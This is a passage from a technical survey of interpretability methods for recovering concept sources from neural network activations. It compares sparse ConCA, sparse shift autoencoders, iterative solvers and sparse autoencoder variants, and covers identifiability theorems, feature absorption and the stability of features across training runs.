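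If different networks isolate the same sources, their most interpretable neurons should have close counterparts in the other networks. Zhou and Klindt found this tendency in all twelve directed comparisons between four vision networks, and more weakly in three language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were positive but not statistically significant. One would also expect this pattern if simple features were both easier to interpret and more common across networks. The theorem requires as many neurons as sources, so it does not predict a separate neuron for each source in a layer with superposition.

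### Sparse Concept Component Analysis

Liu and colleagues instead treat the log-probabilities of concept values as the sources, based on their theorem that activations are approximately mixtures of them. An ordinary sparsity penalty would push these log-probabilities towards 0, which means certainty, and so favour codes in which every concept is present. Their method therefore exponentiates the log-probabilities to recover probabilities, then applies the penalty to those.

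Sparse Concept Component Analysis (sparse ConCA) estimates the sources with an autoencoder:

ŝ = R(W_e x + b_e)
x̂ = W_d ŝ + b_d
minimise the average of ‖x̂ − x‖² + α·S(g(ŝ))

Here R is a normalisation step or dropout (randomly switching off units during training), g replaces the exponential, S is usually the ℓ1 norm, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The encoder has no ReLU.

The true exponential grows so fast that it can make training unstable, so Liu and colleagues tried three smoother functions:

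| Source value | Exponential | SoftPlus | ELU | SELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.09 | 3.05 | 3.00 | 3.15 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.31 | −0.63 | −1.11 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.95 | −1.67 |

SoftPlus approaches 0 for absent concepts, as the exponential does. ELU and SELU have a similar shape but become negative. An ℓ1 norm takes absolute values, so with these two functions it would penalise absent concepts most and concepts certain to be present not at all, which is the reverse of the intended effect. Yet all three functions performed similarly in most configurations, and the strength of the penalty also made little difference. Liu and colleagues also tested the true exponential, after limiting the range of the activations to make it usable. It did slightly worse than SoftPlus, with a correlation of about 0.70 instead of 0.73 on the test described below. The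 experiments therefore give little evidence that sparsity after exponentiation is responsible for the method's performance.

The probabilities of a concept's values always sum to 1, so the ℓ1 norm of the exact probabilities is the same for every text, and penalising it has no effect on which code is chosen. The penalty matters only because the autoencoder does not enforce these sums. Without that constraint, however, the encoder can reduce a SoftPlus penalty by subtracting a large constant from every source, while the decoder's offset restores the reconstruction. LayerNorm, which rescales each code to mean zero and variance one, prevents this unless a learned offset follows it. Liu and colleagues instead justify normalisation as protection against overfitting when there are more sources than dimensions.

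### Tests against sparse autoencoders

Liu and colleagues trained sparse ConCA and three types of sparse autoencoder, all with 32,768 features, on last-layer activations for 200 million tokens. The main test used the same 27 concepts as their entropy estimates, each defined by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "accept" and "accepted" or "Austria" and "Vienna". They used the output of a linear probe for each concept as an estimate of its log-probability, matched each concept to one feature, and averaged the correlations between the estimates and the matched features.

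| Model | ConCA, LayerNorm | ConCA, BatchNorm | Best SAE | Top-k SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Liu and colleagues summarise the scores as roughly 0.70–0.80 for ConCA and 0.60–0.70 for sparse autoencoders, but the best autoencoder reached 0.76. ConCA did about as well as that autoencoder when it used BatchNorm, which normalises each feature across a batch of inputs. ConCA's advantage thus depends heavily on the type of normalisation, although every version applies its penalty after exponentiation.

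The test also seems to favour ConCA. The reference is a linear function of the activation, and ConCA features are nearly linear too, whereas most sparse autoencoder features are zero on most inputs. The evaluation exponentiates both methods' features. This suits log-probabilities, but it turns autoencoder values of 0 and 10 into 1 and about 22,000, so a few large values can dominate the correlation. Choosing the best of 32,768 features also raises every score. With 100 words, the best of that many random, independent features would have a correlation of about 0.4.

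Results on other tasks were mixed. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on the features for 113 classification data sets, using 4 to 128 labelled examples. ConCA often scored higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. It did better on nearly all of eight data sets that differed from the training data, for example because of translation or altered names. In the earlier simulation with five binary concepts, its features had a correlation of 0.81 with the probe outputs, compared with 0.64 for a sparse autoencoder. The simulation did not test superposition, because the activations had as many dimensions as there were log-probabilities.

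### Codes that are sparse only after exponentiation

Liu and colleagues cite the dictionary learning theorems covered earlier to argue that sparsity can make the sources unique. Those theorems require the code that multiplies A to have few non-zero entries, which is not true of log-probabilities. Suppose a text is French with probability 0.98, English with 0.019 and German with 0.001. The probabilities are nearly sparse, but their logarithms are −0.02, −3.96 and −6.91. The entries largest in magnitude belong to the languages that are probably absent, and they can have the largest effect on the activation.

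With more sources than dimensions, the penalty hardly restricts these entries. In the three-column example, the codes (−8, −9, −7) and (−7, −8, −8.41) give the same activation. The exponentials of their entries sum to 0.0014 and 0.0015, so the penalty is nearly the same for both, but the probabilities they imply differ by factors of 2.7 to 4.1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established that recovery is unique, and that A may not satisfy the conditions for it. They suggest non-negativity or bounded ranges as alternative constraints, because the exponentiated sources should be probabilities.

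The encoder can read out some concepts well, but it cannot in general invert an overcomplete mixture. Before normalisation, its 32,768 outputs are linear functions of only d activation values, plus offsets. LayerNorm then only subtracts the same number from every output and divides them all by another. Liu and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear step in sparse autoencoders may be unnecessary, but for complete codes this is convincing only if there is no superposition.

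### Sources with different effects on the input

Researchers can also use the sources' effects on the input. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) starts from a representation that contains the true sources up to an unknown rotation. This rotation cannot be determined from the distribution of Gaussian sources, so *DSReg* uses each source's footprint, the set of observed variables that change when the source changes.

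Suppose an object's position affects pixels 1 and 2, and its colour affects pixels 2 and 3, making four links between sources and pixels. If a rotation mixes the sources, each new source affects all three pixels, making six links. Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the fewest links recovers the sources up to order and sign, provided that no two sources affect exactly the same pixels and that effects do not cancel systematically. Two sources may share some pixels, and one may affect every pixel that another affects, plus others.

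This requires no labels or decoder, but researchers have to estimate how the input depends on the sources, which the activations alone do not show. The condition is natural for objects in an image but less natural for text, where properties such as language and formality can both affect almost every word. The theorem also assumes as many dimensions as sources.

### Changes between inputs

Comparing inputs can isolate a few sources even when the total number exceeds the number of dimensions. Suppose a researcher has two collections of texts, and the only difference in the covariance of the sources is that source k has variance σ² in one and τ² in the other. The covariance matrices of the activations, C and C′, then satisfy

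C′ − C = (τ² − σ²) a_k a_kᵀ

The contributions of the unchanged sources cancel, and the remaining matrix gives the direction a_k. If the variances of several sources change, one comparison gives only the subspace spanned by those sources' directions, so the researcher needs more collections of texts. Someone also has to sort the texts into suitable collections, which is a weak form of supervision.

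*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* applies the same idea to pairs of texts. If x = As for both texts in a pair, the difference between their activations is

x′ − x = A(s′ − s)

and only the sources that changed contribute to it. The method fits a linear autoencoder (with offsets) to these differences while limiting the average number of non-zero entries in the code. In practice it limits the ℓ1 norm instead. Nobody has to label which concepts changed.

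For example, suppose that a third of the pairs change only the language, a third change only whether the text mentions a dog, and a third change both. The average number of changes is 4/3. If the second source also included the first, a pair that changed only the language would appear to change both, and the average would rise to 5/3. If both concepts changed in every pair, the average would be 2 either way and the method could not separate them.

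Proposition 2 in the paper guarantees recovery up to order, sign and scale under these conditions:

- The columns of A for all concepts that ever change are linearly independent, so there cannot be more such concepts than dimensions.
- For each of these concepts, the pairs in which it stays fixed include, between them, changes in every other one.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, which excludes concepts that are strictly on or off.
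- The sparsity limit equals the true average number of changes.

Pairs of texts can separate concepts that single texts cannot. In the earlier example of Paris and France, sparse codes left the direction for Paris undetermined. But if one text in a pair mentions Paris and the other mentions Lyon, "Paris" can change between them while "France" stays fixed.

The paper compares the method with a public sparse autoencoder from Gemma Scope and with linear probes, which have access to concept labels. The mean correlation coefficients for activations of Gemma 2 2B were:

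| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| One of two correlated concepts changes | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The clearest gain is for correlated concepts, where each pair changed only one of the two concepts. On the four real-world data sets, the advantage over Gemma Scope is smaller, and for refusal and biographies it is less than the variation between the method's runs. The labelled probes did better on all four data sets.

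Choosing the pairs is a form of supervision. The paper describes suitable pairs as easy to obtain and suggests sampling any two prompts from a data set. This is reasonable if the data set varies in only a few ways. But two random texts from a general collection can differ in almost any concept, so the changing concepts would probably outnumber the dimensions. The difference between two codes with k active sources each can also have up to 2k non-zero entries, making it less sparse than either code. Even with well-chosen pairs, the theorem assumes that the number of changing concepts is known. Larger codes improved steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations) but substantially lowered the mean correlation coefficient.

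## Fitting the sparse model with autoencoders and iterative solvers

To search for a sparse solution, researchers usually minimise a loss over a learned dictionary Â and the codes ŝ together:

average of ½‖x − Âŝ‖² + λ‖ŝ‖₁

The columns of Â are limited to a length of at most one, because the ℓ1 norm of the codes depends on the columns' length. The parameter λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the ℓ1 norm. Classical dictionary learning solves for each code separately with an iterative algorithm, while a sparse autoencoder computes each code in one pass.

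### Solving for one code

If Â is fixed, the loss is convex in ŝ. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts from ŝ = 0 and repeats

ŝ ← S(ŝ + ηÂᵀ(x − Âŝ))

The expression in the outer brackets raises each source in proportion to how well its column matches the unexplained part of the activation. The function S then moves every value towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero. The step size η can be at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of ÂᵀÂ.

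FISTA, the fast version, adds momentum. It takes each step from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change. Its error shrinks at least as fast as 1/t² after t steps, compared with 1/t for ISTA. The difference is visible on the earlier matrix with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. For the activation (1, 1), with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the codes are:

| Step | ISTA | FISTA |
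|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.45, 0.45, 0.66) | (0.45, 0.45, 0.66) |
| 10 | (0.38, 0.38, 0.75) | (0.31, 0.31, 0.85) |
| 20 | (0.31, 0.31, 0.85) | (0, 0, 1.32) |
| 63 | (0, 0, 1.30) | (0, 0, 1.31) |

Both algorithms converge to a solution in which only the third source is active, with a value of 1.31, which is λ below the 1.41 needed for exact reconstruction. This bias, called shrinkage, affects every method that uses an ℓ1 penalty.

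### Updating the dictionary

Once the codes are known, finding the best dictionary Â is a least-squares problem. Classical dictionary learning alternates between solving for the codes and updating Â. The 2009 paper *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* adapts this method to large data sets. Its algorithm draws one activation at a time, solves for its code, adds the result to running sums, and updates the dictionary from those sums, so it does not need to revisit old activations.

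*Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2013) proves that alternation converges to the true dictionary if it starts close enough. For k active sources, the permitted starting error is of order 1/k². With ten active sources and the unknown constant set to 1, that is 0.01, or an angle of about 0.6 degrees per column. A random starting column is typically almost at right angles to the true one. The clustering algorithm of Arora and colleagues can give a better start, under its own strict conditions. The theorem does not cover random starts, although they can also work, as the simulations below show.

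### Three kinds of sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder computes

ŝ = σ(W_e x + b_e)
x̂ = Âŝ + b

where σ is a simple function that sets many values to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together by gradient descent. With W_e = ηÂᵀ, an offset of −ηλ and ReLU as σ, the encoder performs exactly the first step of ISTA for non-negative codes. In the example above, it would stop at (0.45, 0.45, 0.66), with all three sources active. Training can find better weights than these, but the encoder still gets only one step. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) therefore defines a sparse autoencoder as amortised sparse inference, meaning that one learned function replaces a separate optimisation for each activation.

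The main versions differ in σ. The table applies them to two sets of four values from the encoder's linear map.

| Version | Output for (2, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5) | Output for (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −1) | Control of sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 0.9, 0.3, 0) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0) | ℓ1 penalty |
| TopK with k = 2 | (2, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0) | Fixed number of active features |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 | (2, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Penalty on the number of active features |

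The penalty in the ReLU version shrinks the code's values toward zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, confirmed this by keeping the same features active in each code and refitting their values. The refit raised the values on average for ReLU autoencoders but not for TopK autoencoders. TopK's drawback is that it gives every token the same number of features, however simple or complicated the text is.

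JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. Its output jumps at a threshold, so ordinary gradients can't be used to learn the threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learned it with straight-through estimators, which substitute an approximate gradient. They report more accurate reconstruction than TopK at equal sparsity on Gemma 2 9B. Gao and colleagues had found TopK best overall among the versions they compared on other models. Both comparisons are about reconstruction, so they don't show which version recovers more sources.

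### Cost, dictionary size and sparsity

The encoder multiplies the activation by one large matrix. Each ISTA or FISTA step needs two such multiplications, one by Â and one by its transpose, and Barin Pacela and colleagues give 100 to 300 steps as typical. An iterative solver therefore takes roughly 200 to 600 times as much computation per activation as the encoder. Learned ISTA, which turns the steps into network layers with trainable weights, needs only 10 to 20 steps.

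This saving made very large dictionaries practical. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Training still takes a lot of compute. They found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows with the number of features n, roughly as n^0.6 to n^0.65, so ten times as many features require four to four and a half times as many tokens. Features can also die, meaning that they stop activating on any input, and without countermeasures up to 90% did. Starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and adding a loss that trains dead features to explain the remaining error, reduced this to 7% in the largest autoencoder.

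Reconstruction error is a poor guide to the right dictionary size, because it keeps falling as features are added. Gao and colleagues note that in the extreme case described earlier, where every activation has its own feature, reconstruction is perfect but reveals no structure. Most of the other measures they used also improved with dictionary size. Increasing the number of active features, k, made simple explanations based on token patterns less accurate, but gave individual features more concentrated effects on the model's output. These trends broke down as k approached the number of dimensions.

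How serious an error looks depends on the scale used to measure it. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstructions, the replacement scored 98.2% on a common scale where 0% means setting the activations to zero. But the language model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Their fitted scaling law also includes an error that remains however many features are added, about 20% of the variance with 32 active features. This error could be noise or structure that the sparse linear model does not capture. The law cannot hold for unlimited widths, though, because perfect reconstruction is then possible.

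### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes an encoder produces and the best sparse codes for the same activations. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-step encoder cannot close this gap when n > d and any two sources can be active together, even if the activations determine the codes.

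For non-negative sources, the proof is short. Let M = W_e A, so the encoder's linear map turns the sources s into Ms. If source i alone is active with value 1, entry i of Ms must be 1, so Mᵢᵢ = 1. If source j is also active with value 1, entry i becomes Mᵢᵢ + Mᵢⱼ, which must still be 1, so Mᵢⱼ = 0. Repeating this for every pair makes M the identity matrix, which has rank n. But M passes through only d dimensions, so its rank is at most d. Adding an offset does not help if the sources can take a range of values, because only a zero offset gives the right output for all of them.

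O'Neill and colleagues state the theorem for ReLU. The same proof works for TopK and JumpReLU, which also output either zero or the value they received. The theorem does not apply when only one source is active at a time, which is why the earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart allowed perfect recovery.

This result concerns exact recovery in the worst case. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is consistent with earlier proofs that a ReLU encoder with weights near the right ones can recover most random codes. Encoders with several layers can also avoid this limit. The size of the gap therefore has to be measured empirically. In simulations with 16 sources, eight dimensions and three active sources, they first trained encoders directly on the true codes. A network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the one-step encoder. The difference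 was slightly larger with 1,000 sources in 200 dimensions. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, classical sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the autoencoders.

### Perfect reconstruction without recovery

Most sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations, and researchers often judge them by how well they do it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the error can be zero even if no learned feature matches a source. They study sources so rare that usually at most one is active. The loss is then zero if and only if

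aᵢ = Âσ(W_e aᵢ)

for every source i. Nothing in this equation requires the columns of Â to be the true directions.

For example, take two non-negative sources with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let the encoder's rows be (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let the columns of Â be (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Source 1 alone gives the code (2, 1), and the decoder returns

2·(2/3, −1/3) + 1·(−1/3, 2/3) = (1, 0)

Source 2 gives the code (1, 2), which the decoder turns into (0, 1). The decoder also reconstructs every mixture exactly, but each feature responds to both sources, and neither column is a true direction.

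A strict sparsity limit, such as TopK with k = 1, would exclude this solution because it uses two features for one source. But researchers do not know the true number of active sources, and a k set too high allows such mixtures. In simulations by Tang and colleagues with about ten active sources, TopK autoencoders recovered all the sources at k = 32, 94% at k = 64 and 87% at k = 128.

Training can also stall at a solution with a high loss. Tang and colleagues use the same two directions and a two-unit autoencoder in which only the stronger unit may be active. Unit 1 has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder column (½, ½), and unit 2 is dead, with all its weights at zero.

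| Active source | Activation | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | ¼ + ¼ = ½ |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | ¼ + ¼ = ½ |

If both sources have weight 1 in the loss, the total is 1. Giving each source its own unit would bring it to 0, but no small change leads there. With the encoder fixed, one column has to serve both activations, and their average is the best choice. With the decoder fixed, suppose the code for source 1 is c. The squared error is then

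(1 − c/2)² + (c/2)² = 1 − c + c²/2

which is smallest at c = 1, the current value. Changing both together does not help either. Unit 1 can only produce points on one line, and no line through the origin brings the total error for (1, 0) and (0, 1) below 1. A slight increase in unit 2's weights has no effect, because unit 1 still gives the stronger response.

Tang and colleagues prove that similar traps exist for many ways of dividing the sources among units in which at least one unit responds to several sources. Restarting dead units is a common way to escape such traps. When Tang and colleagues did this with an autoencoder with 131,072 features on activations of Llama 3.1 8B, it reached a lower loss. But a lower loss does not guarantee that the features are closer to the sources, as the zero-loss example shows.

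### Feature absorption

Sparsity itself can favour the wrong features when one concept implies another. In the earlier example, the direction for Paris could absorb the direction for France, which made the code for a text about Paris sparser. This also lowers the ℓ1 penalty. If the two directions are perpendicular unit vectors and both sources have value 1, the true code has an ℓ1 norm of 2, whereas a single unit column halfway between them produces the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The "France" feature then stays off for every text about Paris, an effect called feature absorption.

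This failure is particularly misleading because the damaged feature's strongest examples are still all about France, so only a search for missing examples would reveal the gap. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for words starting with S that comes to represent only the short ones.

Tang and colleagues prove that hierarchies of concepts make absorption possible. In their example, one unit responds to four dog breeds. Reducing its encoder weights enough pushes the weakest of the four responses below the threshold, so the unit responds to only three breeds and a new unit can respond to the fourth. The proof shows that an encoder can produce this pattern, but not that training will tend to produce it. The ℓ1 calculation above gives a reason why it would.

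Their remedy, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that holds some encoder rows and decoder columns near directions the researcher already knows. They tested it on 1,000 simulated sources in 768 dimensions, using autoencoders with 16,000 features. They counted a source as recovered if its similarity to some encoder row exceeded 0.95, and left the anchored sources out of the score.

| Autoencoder | Recovered | Recovered with anchoring | Mean similarity | Mean similarity with anchoring |
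|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 | 0.988 |

BatchTopK limits the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number for each input. The improvement from anchoring is small compared with the difference between versions. The best of 16,000 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.15, so the ReLU autoencoder did only slightly better than chance. The score may somewhat understate how well the autoencoder recovers sources, since an encoder row can read out a source correctly without pointing in its direction.

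For real images, Tang and colleagues used class labels to make 30 anchors, each the average activation of CLIP, an image and text model, over all pictures in a class. The share of class averages that a TopK autoencoder matched rose from 0% to 24%. But a class average is not necessarily a source. The average for black bears, for instance, probably includes some forest. Anchoring also requires knowing some concepts in advance, which unsupervised unmixing is supposed to avoid.

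Narayanaswamy and colleagues use a method that doesn't require known directions. They mask 30% of the tokens in the training text by replacing them with "...", which breaks up words that usually occur together. They report a score that is higher when there is less absorption. With about 20 active features, it rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia 160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. With 80 active features on Gemma, it fell slightly, from 99.0 to 97.3. Masking can break up accidental associations between words, but presumably not logical ones, such as the link between Paris and France.

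### New combinations of known sources

An encoder that has learned which sources usually occur together may fail when they occur in new combinations. Barin Pacela and colleagues designed simulations to test this and to find out whether the encoder or the dictionary causes any failure. They mixed the sources with a random Gaussian matrix and drew active values uniformly between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, ten sources were active, and they set the number of dimensions using the recovery bound with C = 2, which gives 47 dimensions for 100 sources.

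Source 1 occurred only with sources from the first half of the list during training, and only with sources from the second half in the test. All sources appeared in training, so only the combinations were new. Another task was to predict from the code whether source 1 exceeded 0.5.

| Method | Dictionary | Code | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | True matrix A | FISTA | 0.95 or above at every size |
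| Dictionary learning | Learned by alternation | FISTA | About 0.98 with 100 sources, 0.3 with 10,000 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned with the encoder | One pass | Mostly 0.2–0.5 |
| Swap test | Taken from the autoencoder | FISTA | Mostly 0.15–0.4 |

These scores mainly cover familiar combinations. On new ones, the oracle's MCC stayed at 0.83 or above, and its codes predicted the label with about 97% accuracy. The activations therefore contained enough information, and the other methods' failures came from learning. Classical dictionary learning scored about the same on familiar and new combinations, even when its dictionary was poor. With up to 500 sources, its codes predicted the label for new combinations more accurately than a linear probe on the raw activations (92% against 83%). The autoencoders' codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations.

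The swap test keeps the autoencoder's dictionary but replaces its encoder with FISTA. The score barely changed in most cases, but it should have risen sharply if the encoder were the main problem. Barin Pacela and colleagues therefore attribute the low scores to the dictionary, whose columns pointed in the wrong directions even though their lengths were right. Varying λ in FISTA raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some autoencoders with 5,000 sources, still far below the oracle. The test does not rule out the encoder as a cause, because poor codes during training could have led to the poor dictionary.

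TopK was the exception. With 100 sources, 90% of its dictionary columns were close to the true ones, and FISTA with this dictionary reached an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations. Five rounds of classical dictionary learning raised that to 0.94, which took about 50 rounds from a random start. But only about half of the features that TopK's own encoder activated were correct, and in a separate experiment of the same size, TopK's MCC levelled off at around 0.4. At this scale, TopK's encoder therefore appears to have been weaker than its dictionary, as the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues would suggest.

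TopK's advantage disappeared with 5,000 sources. Its columns, like those from classical dictionary learning, then had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true columns, about what random directions would have after matching.

Two features of the design probably made the results worse. The first is the small amount of training data. The experiments that varied the number of sources always used 5,000 training activations. With ten active sources out of 10,000, each source was active in only five of them on average, which is very few examples for learning a direction in about 138 dimensions. Dictionary learning may therefore have collapsed more because data was scarce than because there were many sources. Barin Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data only with 100 sources. There, dictionary learning improved from 0.5 with 100 activations to 0.98 with 1,000, while the autoencoders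 stayed below 0.5 even with 100,000.

The ℓ1 penalty used to train the autoencoders was also very weak, at 0.0001 compared with 0.1 for FISTA. In the smaller simulations, the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders activated about 90% of their features when only a few should have been active. A code that dense allows mixed solutions like those Tang and colleagues describe. The check on λ varied only the FISTA penalty, so better tuning might have helped the autoencoders.

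### From simulations to language models

In the simulations, x = As held exactly, the matrix was well suited to sparse recovery, and the researchers knew the number of sources. An autoencoder that fails under these conditions disproves the claim that a sparse code with low error must contain the true sources. Its MCC doesn't estimate how well autoencoders trained on language models recover sources, because those autoencoders see far more data. If a model had a million sources with 100 active per token, each source would appear about 400,000 times on average in four billion tokens. But some concepts are much rarer than others. When O'Neill and colleagues made the frequencies of their simulated sources similarly uneven, the MCC of the fully unsupervised methods fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6.

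O'Neill and colleagues also compared encoders on the activations of GPT-2 Small, training each with 16,896 features on 406 million tokens. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and a second instance of the model used the explanation to predict which texts would activate the feature. The median F1 score was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both the ordinary autoencoder and an iterative solver. So a more powerful encoder does not necessarily produce less interpretable features. The iterative solver did worse here than in the simulations, possibly because they had not optimised it for this scale.

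High interpretability scores do not establish recovery either. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, built dictionaries out of activations. Their method uses matching pursuit to reconstruct each new activation from those already stored, and adds it to the dictionary if the error is too large. This takes about 1% of the training time of a sparse autoencoder, which allowed them to apply it to a model with 405 billion parameters. Reconstruction was similar to that of sparse autoencoders or slightly worse on Pythia models, and substantially worse on Gemma 2. Automated interpretability scores were comparable. But if *x* = *As* and several sources are active at once, each stored activation is a mixture, so most columns of the dictionary cannot be the directions of single sources.

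## Checking whether the recovered sources are the right ones

Nobody knows the true sources of a real language model, and reconstruction error is a poor guide to them. The simplest check is therefore to repeat the fit with a new random seed and compare the results. If the two runs disagree, at least one is wrong, but they could also agree and both be wrong in the same way. Ruling that out requires information from outside the activations, such as pairs of texts with a known difference.

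### Matching two dictionaries

Features come out in a different order in each run, so researchers first have to pair them across runs, usually by the cosine similarity of their dictionary columns. One-to-one matching chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Many-to-one matching pairs each feature with the most similar feature in the other dictionary, even if several features share the same counterpart.

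Suppose run 1 has the columns (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.2), and run 2 has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Many-to-one matching pairs both run 1 columns with (1, 0), giving similarities of 1 and 0.98, which looks like near-perfect agreement. One-to-one matching must also use (0, 1), so its best pairing has similarities of 1 and 0.2, which shows that run 1 has no good counterpart for (0, 1). The choice seems to matter little on real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two rules produced almost the same set of matched features.

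Many studies count a pair as the same feature if the cosine is at least 0.7. This threshold is far above chance, but it allows an angle of 45 degrees. If one run rotated two perpendicular features by 45 degrees within their plane, each new feature would be an equal mixture of the old ones, and both would pass with a cosine of 0.707.

### How much two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their initial weights. They counted a feature as shared between two runs if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only about 30% of features were shared for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for those with 32,768 features trained on Pythia 160M. Even with nine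 runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any other run.

Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with ReLU and an ℓ1 penalty shared more features than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

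Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that better training choices can avoid much of this inconsistency. Their score is a version of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) that uses the cosine similarity of dictionary columns instead of the correlation of sources. A TopK autoencoder with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M scored 0.80. This is close to a best case, because they tried many training settings and kept the one with the highest score.

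The 0.80 does not contradict the 42%, because it is an average similarity rather than a share of features, ignores the encoder, and comes from a dictionary half the size. Similarity also differed widely between common and rare features. It averaged 0.51 for features that activated fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. A single run is therefore least reliable for rare concepts.

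The share of features that recur across runs can also rise because the dictionary has shrunk. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on squared weights to TopK autoencoders for Pythia 70M. Among live features, the share found in all three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active features per token, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features stayed live, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from choosing a smaller dictionary, but they did not train a smaller one without the penalty to check.

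### Unstable features and shared subspaces

Estimating how often a feature recurs takes more than two runs, so Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For each feature in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature. This share averaged about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on more data reduced the proportion of unstable features, but it levelled off at around 8% after ten billion tokens.

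Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. They used this ratio to make the comparison fairer, because unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The descriptions of unstable features also more often concerned punctuation or fragments of words.

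The unstable features also occupied a similar subspace in each run. Their columns had an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they fill) of 59–65% of the layer's width, compared with about 80% for stable features. The main directions of this subspace in one run captured the unstable features of other runs well. A leftover rotation would produce this pattern, because it changes the individual directions but not the subspace they span.

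To test the explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues simulated 100 sources in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. They gave 80 sources generic directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features for the other 20 reappeared with a probability of about 0.25. Because those 20 directions share a plane, the spark of this dictionary is at most 3, so the uniqueness theorems do not apply.

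The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the evidence from the simulation. An effective rank of 59–65% is about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and a random direction would have around 60% of its squared length in a subspace that large. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

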